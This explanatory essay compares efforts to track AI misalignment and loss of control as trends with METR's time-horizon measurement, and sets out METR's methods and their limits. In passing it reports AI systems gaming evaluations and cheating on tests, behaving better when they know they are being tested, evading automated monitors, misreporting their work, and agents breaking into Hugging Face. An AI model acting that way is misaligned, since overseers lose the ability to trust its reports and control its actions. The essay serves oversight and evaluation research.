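# Measuring loss of control and misalignment as trends, compared with METR's time horizon

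## What is being measured, and why people want a trend line

An AI model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *Loss of control* is more serious and occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Researchers have studied both for years but have not agreed on how to tell whether either problem is growing, or how fast. Work on *capability*, meaning what a model can do when it tries, is further along. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. It publishes a graph of the task length that the best models at each date can complete with a 50% success rate. METR calls this length a model's *time horizon*, and for the best models it has grown exponentially since 2019.

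Few research results are as prominent as METR's time horizon graph. Thompson (2026) wrote that "one chart dominates the discourse" among people who think AI is the most important technology of their lifetime. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph* acknowledges that researchers, engineers and business people repost it endlessly. It also notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

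METR built the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks are useful only for a limited time. Models do badly on a benchmark's fixed set of tasks at first, then improve until they all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Anyone who wanted to describe progress over many years had to compare the easy tests of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judge by intuition how much harder the later ones were. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, said the project came from wanting "a Y-axis, basically", meaning one quantity that applies to weak and strong models alike.

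Misalignment has no such axis yet, as *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) illustrates. The essay can cite METR's curve for capability. For alignment, it reports improvement on several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written specifications, and says this improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. But the graphs are based on the writer's intuition, which is why the title calls them fake.

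### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A sixteen-year-old is home for the evening with the family car in the drive. The car will go missing only if the teenager can drive, is willing to take it without asking, and can get the keys. A driving test measures only the first of these, so the parents can't use even a perfect score to judge the other two.

AI researchers split up the risk from a model in much the same way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has the *capability* to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that fails a test only because it did not try therefore still has the capability. *Propensity* is how often a model does the thing when it has the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda,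 recommends measuring propensity alongside dangerous capabilities, because capabilities alone do not show how likely harm is.

*Opportunity* covers what surrounds the model: its tools, its permissions, and the checks on its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a narrow capability can matter a lot when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right workflow. A report in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the science of capabilities is too immature to support systematic governance, and proposes working for now on the factors outside the model.

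Simple arithmetic shows why the three need separate measurements. Over some period,

harmful events = opportunities × rate of attempts per opportunity × share of attempts that succeed.

The middle term is propensity. The last depends on capability and on safeguards. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, and its successor in only 1 of every 10,000. Propensity has halved. If users meanwhile hand the successor ten times as many tasks, 100,000 instead of 10,000, the number of attempts goes from 2 to 10. A graph of propensity and a graph of incidents would then slope in opposite directions, and both would be correct. (The formula describes harm that starts with the model. In misuse a person supplies the intent, and what counts is the model's propensity to go along.)

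Some evidence suggests that propensity is a distinct quantity from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends item response theory, the statistical method examiners use to place test-takers and questions on one scale. In the standard model, more ability always means a better chance of success. With a propensity, the chance of success is highest within a band and falls on either side. For example, a system can fail by being too reckless or too cautious. The paper tests four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in performance. However, these traits are mild and a model has little reason to hide them, so it is harder to say whether the same approach would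 work for deception.

### Three horizontal axes

A *scaling trend* is a relation between a measured quantity and something else that grows from one model generation to the next, regular enough to extrapolate to models that do not exist yet. The choice of horizontal axis determines what a reader can conclude from the trend, so it matters as much as the choice of vertical axis, which gets most of the attention.

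One candidate is **training compute**, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A trend against compute supports conditional forecasts: if a company trains with ten times as much, expect this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds such a forecast from the relation

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

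As a hypothetical example, if the time horizon doubled twice a year while compute doubled three times a year, and compute growth then fell by half, the horizon would double only once a year. The weak point is the data, since the paper estimates the ratio between these growth rates only from OpenAI's models, which had the best coverage of both quantities.

METR's own graph plots against release date. Dates are public, and a trend against them gives planners what they most want, a forecast by calendar year. But release date is only a proxy for the money, compute, research ideas and company decisions that drive the change. Rein told AXRP of having been extremely sceptical of putting time on the horizontal axis, expecting the accidents of who got which chips to swamp any pattern. The steadiness of the trend was a surprise, and Rein now thinks of it as closer to an economic model than to a benchmark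 result. Rein also allowed that exponential growth in spending may be the whole cause, in which case the trend would bend when money runs short. Companies that notice misaligned behaviour also train against it before the next release, so a misalignment trend that falls over time mixes the nature of the models with the efforts of the people correcting them.

The third option is **measured capability**, usually a score that combines many benchmarks. This axis suits the question of whether models become safer simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that capability scores closely track training compute. It argued that some safety problems fade with scale while others worsen or emerge, and that anyone who publishes a safety test should report how strongly its scores correlate with capability.

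A recent example is *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models connect abstract human rights to people's actual lives and scores both capability and harm avoidance. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and harm avoidance by 0.11. Within those two families, higher capability came with almost no gain in this kind of safety. The benchmark covers physical and social harms to people in its scenarios, and the result does not carry over to models that pursue aims of their own.

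Telling whether an improvement follows release date or capability requires plotting the rate against both. Suppose a company's best models misreport their own work in 8% of long tasks in 2024, 4% in 2025 and 2% in 2026, so the rate halves every year. In 2026 the company also releases a small model that is no more capable than its best model of 2025. If the small model misreports 4% of the time, the improvement follows capability. If it misreports 2% of the time, the improvement follows the date and is due to whatever changed in training that year.

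Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a unit of AI capability that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. Stretching some parts of the capability score more than others would turn a straight line plotted against it into a curve. Whether the line rises or falls is more reliable, because it stays the same under any change of score that keeps the models in the same order.

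### What METR set out to do

METR has said it plans to measure trends in more than capability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes work on automated monitors, which are systems that read a model's actions or reasoning and flag misbehaviour. The aim was to "establish scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors". An early finding was that models with longer time horizons are better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. A scaling law would help show which ability grows faster, and therefore whether oversight becomes more or less effective as models improve. METR also hoped to work out how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. For 2026, METR added the goal of systematically tracking unintended model behaviours over time.

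By February 2026 the first of these plans had produced a graph, which appears in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter. One axis shows how accurately monitors detected agents pursuing a hidden second task, and the other shows the relative capability of the monitor and agent models.

The same report announced a move towards *propensity evaluations*, which test whether AI systems may take catastrophic actions in practice, not just whether they could. METR described it as fairly simple to sample a model's behaviour in many situations with tools such as Petri, an open-source auditing program from Anthropic. The difficulty is that models typically know when they are being tested and, according to METR, can and do choose to behave better. METR listed several possible solutions: building highly realistic simulations, which it was not sure anyone could do; using a model's internal activity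 or written reasoning to detect when it is thinking about being tested; and tracking real incidents at companies.

The last of these has since become more prominent. In its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR asked what agents inside AI companies were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed given the safeguards. These questions roughly correspond to capability, propensity and opportunity. To assess propensity, METR put little weight on benchmarks or staged demonstrations, and relied more on incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own adversarial testing. It also plotted how far the agent in each incident overstepped its bounds against how deceptively it acted, so neither axis of the chart is time.

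In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR then called on companies to track such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent investigation. The article puts METR's own tally at 44. METR's listed updates from then until early November include attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, reviews of company risk reports and testimony to the US Senate on anticipating incidents, but no trend line for misbehaviour.

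### Whether such a graph would help

The simplest argument for a trend line is early warning. Rein told AXRP that METR's main worry is that AI systems take over most of the work of AI research and progress accelerates sharply. A model might then understand its evaluators' methods well enough to game them, or write harmless-looking reasoning while doing its real thinking elsewhere. Measurements taken before that point are the ones people can trust most. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* gives a similar reason for urgency. It reports no very significant scheming in models so far, calls this perhaps the best news in AI safety, and warns that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard. A baseline therefore has to be established before any such scheming begins.

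A trend line also lets people set thresholds for action. In its *AI action plan comment*, submitted to the US government in March 2025, METR suggested preparing rules that would require developers to report training runs and accept outside oversight above certain scales, and to tighten security above some level of capability. Companies that have set limits for releasing a model have also based them on capability. People would have to agree on how to count misbehaviour before anyone could write a comparable rule for it, such as a halt if the rate of sabotage doubles between model generations.

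A shared measure might also settle arguments. *Four fake graphs* holds that more capable models have also become more aligned, while *Safetywashing* warns against assuming this, and each relies on its own tests. But it is unclear how much a graph would settle. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that techno-optimists cite METR's time horizon graph as proof that human-level AI is near, while worriers cite it as proof that catastrophe is approaching.

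*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) is the sharpest criticism of this kind of measurement. Its author built one of the tasks in METR's own collection and is now "less proud" of the work. The essay asks whose decisions the time-horizon graph has informed, and its main example is the venture capital firm Sequoia. In January 2026, Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and cited METR for it. The essay argues that AI companies and their investors get the gains from automation while everyone else bears the risk, so information that mostly helps those companies and investors does net harm. It also argues that METR's graph helps to cause the growth it records, and compares it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because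 every company invested to keep up with the curve.

The best counter-argument that *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* offers is that governments also use the graph, and may be better aligned with their citizens than companies are. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* lends this some support by describing the graph as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad survey of the science of AI risk. A commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* raised a different objection, that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have influenced the earlier models that established the trend. The commenter added that scaling laws do not depend on anyone's will and are closer to physics than to Moore's law.

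The point about dates is correct but limited, since Sequoia was writing ten months after publication. The point about physics depends on whether the horizontal axis shows compute or date. Investors' beliefs may well have no effect on the time horizon that a given amount of compute produces, but they do affect how fast compute grows each year, and under the formula in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* the time horizon grows in proportion. A graph that attracts investment could therefore make the time horizon rise faster by date without changing how it rises with compute. The essay says this has probably happened, but it identifies no investment that the graph caused.

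The objection also applies much less to misalignment than to capability. The essay exempts METR's work on monitoring, on the grounds that testing how well people can monitor a model implies that developers should make models easier to monitor. A rising trend in sabotage or deception would be unlikely to attract venture capital, though a falling one might. For a falling trend, the more relevant concern is the older warning in *Safetywashing* that companies can present capability gains as safety gains by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway.

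## How METR computes a time horizon and what the trend shows

A model's *50% time horizon* is how long human experts take on tasks that the model should complete half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, although people often mistake it for how long the model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

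### Timing the humans

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The other seven, which METR rates at eight hours each, are open-ended machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

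To measure how long each task takes people, METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average. It gave them the same working environment as the AI agents, paid bonuses for success and speed, and recorded their screens to catch cheating. METR's own staff timed the one-step tasks. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits METR's method, which works in ratios throughout. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated one for each. In RE-Bench, where the aim is to get the best possible result, METR set the task length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had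 worked for seven to nine hours.

METR measures task times with skilled people who haven't seen the code before, so it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. People who already know the code can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

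### Running the agents and marking the results

A language model cannot do these tasks by itself, so METR connects it to a *scaffold*, a program that lets the model run commands and returns the results in a loop. Staff first try the model on a small development set, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger test set (the 2025 paper used eight runs).

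METR then checks for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend. Other models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a continuous score, METR sets the passing threshold at roughly human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way through a hard research problem usually fails.

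The method depends on human time being related to how hard a task is for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' average success rate fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, with a correlation of −0.91. This was stronger than the average correlation between two models' results, which was 0.73. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

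### Fitting the curve

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to success against the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not dominate the result.

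A model with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.7 has roughly a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour task. Eight hours is two doublings above two hours, so the bracket equals −2 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(1.4)). Since exp(1.4) is about 4.06, the result is about 0.20.

The same curve gives the *80% time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time. For a probability of 0.8, β times the number of doublings below *h* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With a β of 0.7, that is almost exactly two doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 30 minutes. This example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, at 59 minutes for 50% and around 15 minutes for 80%, which implies the same β.

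(In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the formula with natural logarithms. That changes the size of β, from 0.7 to about 1.0 in this example, and leaves the curve as it was.)

A 50% chance of success at two hours is an average over tasks, and a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. When METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it had passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

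Someone deciding which tasks to give an agent without checking its work would want a success rate much higher than 50%, or even 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The data are most informative at 50%, where the curve is steepest.

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit thousands of times on resampled data, drawing first task families, then tasks within them, then individual runs. This shows how much the horizon might change if METR had chosen other tasks of the same sort. For recent models, it often varies by a factor of two in either direction.

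### From horizons to a doubling time

Finally, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days.

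The doubling time is more certain than any single model's time horizon. If METR picked tasks that were easy for their length, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, but the doubling time would stay about the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human task times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

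Small differences in doubling time soon lead to large differences in growth. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. That factor is 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time and about 10 for a 3.6-month one. Over three years, the factors are about 35 and 1,000.

METR has published three main versions of the trend. The original, published in March 2025, covered models from 2019 onwards. Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR published the third version on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the TH2 tasks. Some of these would take people far longer than anything in the earlier suite, and some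 are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to March 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
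| Original tasks, 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The headline doubling time fell from seven months in early 2025 to four in early 2026. About half of the fall came from leaving out the slower early years, and the other half from changing the tasks. By the end of 2025, the original tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019 and 165 days when measured from 2023. Switching to the new tasks reduced the second figure to 131 days. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and regards the new suite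 as better overall.

Growth seems to have sped up, since the doubling time is shorter for later starting years with either set of tasks. How much it has sped up is harder to tell, because the 3.6 months in the latest update is based on yet another set of tasks. Comparing it with the earlier 130.8 days therefore does not separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks.

### The latest horizons

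In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following estimates from the data file behind the interactive chart on METR's results page. All use Time Horizon 1.1, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
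| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, because its fitted curve is flatter. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

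The growth is clear over a longer period. On the same suite, METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The horizon reached 17.4 hours about 37 months later, nearly 300 times as long. That is a little over eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months.

METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and it endorsed no figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. Faisal reports that on the November update's longer tasks, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week.

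That result allows a rough check on how well the trend forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a prediction from January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a possible acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, which is about a working week. The outcome was near the top of Cotra's range and at least double what the long-run trend implied, though the tasks have changed. Growth stayed exponential, but at a faster rate than the long-run trend.

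Extrapolations made today have the same sensitivity. Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to pass one working month, which they count as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven months at the latest rate and fourteen at the original one.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a horizon measured on them does not carry over to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in follow-up studies of other domains, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore have a horizon of hours in programming and minutes in another job, with both doubling at a similar pace.

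To test whether the trend depended on their own tasks, Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems from open-source software. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take a person. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. This is probably because the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take. Weaker models succeeded mainly on those problems, so their measured horizons were too short and later growth looked steeper. Underestimating every problem by the same factor would not have changed the doubling time.

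To account for the messiness of real work, Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation is novel, whether a resource can run out and whether the environment changes during the task. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. Yet on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the less messy and the messier half. However, none of the tasks was very messy. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

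The November update includes some tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did this less well than people. Training by trial and error has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where nobody can quickly judge an answer.

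### A constant chance of failure

Why should success fall so regularly as tasks get longer? The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that for every minute a task would take a person, an agent runs the same small risk of a mistake that it cannot recover from. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Success then decays with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays with time:

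P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% time horizon *h* is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task, because it must get through two hours without a fatal mistake, twice in a row. Metavert uses the same arithmetic to warn about long chains of work. If each of twenty steps is 95% reliable, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time.

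On this account, an agent's horizon doubles when its failure rate per minute halves. An agent with a half-life of two hours has about a 0.6% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. If the half-life is four hours, the chance is about 0.3%. METR's graph would then show a failure rate that has been halving every few months.

The model has one parameter, while METR's logistic curve has two, so the model makes stricter predictions. The table compares the two sets of predictions for the AI system in the earlier example, which has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7.

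| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two are hard to tell apart on tasks of up to two hours but differ greatly on long ones. This difference matters when estimating how often an agent will complete tasks far beyond its horizon.

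METR's figures do not fit a strictly constant hazard. Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, but in Metavert's table it is between a tenth and a quarter. Some of this gap comes from the logistic curve, which a few careless failures on very easy tasks can flatten. When METR treated all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The 50% horizon was then a little over four times the 80% horizon, closer to Ord's factor of three but still above it.

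A gap that wide suggests that the risk per minute is lower on long tasks than on short ones. METR tested the Weibull curve, which allows for this. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did, so it is unclear from the existing data which curve is right.

Ord's explanation treats failure as a chance event that could happen on any run, but GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon every time. It presumably lacked some skill those tasks required, so more attempts would not have helped. The half-life works best as a description of the average over many different tasks.

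The half-life explanation does fit one observation about how models improved. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by GPT-4 and the newer o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in only 2 of 32. A model that changes its approach after a mistake loses time instead of failing the task, and a lower rate of fatal errors means a longer half-life.

### Why the curve is smooth

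Five features of METR's approach help produce a steady trend, and they are a useful checklist for anyone trying to produce one for misalignment.

1. The scale is in natural units and has no upper limit. A task can always be longer, so the scale does not run out as a percentage score does. Hours also mean the same thing at both ends of the scale, so it makes sense to speak of doubling.

2. The tasks span many orders of magnitude, from about a second to about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues began with only the longer tasks and the models of 2023 and 2024, and the doubling time came out at six months or at three depending on which years they included. They wrote the one-step tasks so that they could measure models as weak as GPT-2 and extend the line back to 2019. At the upper end, where tasks are scarce, the estimates become vague.

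3. Difficulty does not depend on the models. Test designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which ties the test to one moment. Standard statistical methods for exams work out a question's difficulty from the answers of the test-takers themselves. METR takes it from human times, so a two-hour task remains a two-hour task whichever models come along later.

4. A program can tell whether the agent succeeded. That makes a thousand runs per model affordable and lets METR mark the models of different years by the same rule. It also restricts the tasks to those with a checkable answer, and requires METR to look for agents that passed by cheating.

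5. Every developer pushes in the same direction. AI companies compete to build models that can do longer tasks, and they spend more on it each year. A company that sees a poor result tries to raise it, as do its rivals, so the separate efforts add up to one steady rise. Misaligned behaviour has no such common direction, because companies train against it while some of the training that makes models more capable may encourage it.

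## Where the time-horizon measurement breaks down

METR's estimates are most reliable for models in the middle of its scale. Near the top, where the best models always are, METR has few tasks, so a handful of results can change a model's estimated horizon by hours.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take over 30. When a model passes most of the tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the upper end of that model's curve. Cotra adds that METR had to guess human completion times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

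METR had already fixed this problem once, but it returned about one model release later. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* quoted METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a ratio of about 11. In January 2026, METR (2026) added more long tasks, and the same model's interval shrank to between 2.7 and 10.4 hours, a ratio of about four. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month, and in early March Cotra gave its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a ratio of more than 12.

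The TH2 tasks of November 2026 again extended the range of task lengths, to about a week of human work. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks four times as long as the current horizon will be of medium difficulty in about seven months. In the title of the update, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Timing people on longer tasks also takes many more hours. If four people each tried twenty new 40-hour tasks, they would spend 3,200 hours in total, more than all the human attempts on the original suite took combined.

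### Choices in the analysis

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The penalty made every model's curve slightly too flat. Strong models succeed more than half the time at most task lengths in the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. Weak models' horizons tended to be too short. METR found that correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Because the mistake lengthened the horizons of newer models and shortened those of older models, it also made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

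METR then analysed the same data in other defensible ways. The results changed most for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper limit of what the task suite can measure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One steepness shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
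| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and allowing for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The version with one shared steepness deserves some weight because it predicted results on unseen tasks better than the others, including METR's standard method.

Errors in the human times can inflate the measured horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks are therefore probably rated that long because one person was slow or one researcher guessed too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. It has little confidence in the result and says that removing the error could lower the best models' horizons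 by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

METR replies that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results inside the published intervals. Even the lowest figure in the table is inside, though barely. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis.

ErnestScribbler found an error that instead makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded task times are too low. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.

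None of this changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and true growth is faster than measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

The *80% time horizon* is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) called it "kind of an afterthought" in a note on the method's limitations. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks independently. When a model improves on very hard tasks, its curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even if it has not become worse at any task.

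### Minutes that do not measure difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen dropped that assumption in their reanalysis of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They related human time to difficulty with a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory, using data on which models had solved which tasks.

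The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph. The new method predicted unseen results better than the baseline on all 12 of the paper's measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these models, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

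These problems change the overall picture only slightly. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and the paper does not challenge the exponential growth. One odd result also partly supports METR. When Fithian and Nguyen plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the points matched METR's almost exactly after rescaling. METR's graph may therefore be a very good record of general ability on these tasks, but with somewhat inaccurate minute labels on one stretch of its vertical axis.

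The same thing could happen at the top of the scale, where it would matter more. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should keep getting harder at the same rate. If difficulty levelled off between one week and one month, horizons would rise quickly through that range with little change in the models, and METR's usual checks would not detect the problem.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. They fitted equally well and agreed about the past, but their forecasts were very different. Past data cannot show whether the curve of horizons against time will continue, steepen or flatten. One reply to critics of the graph is correct that the exponential trend appears whichever curve is used for success against task length, but that is a separate curve from the one Moss questions.

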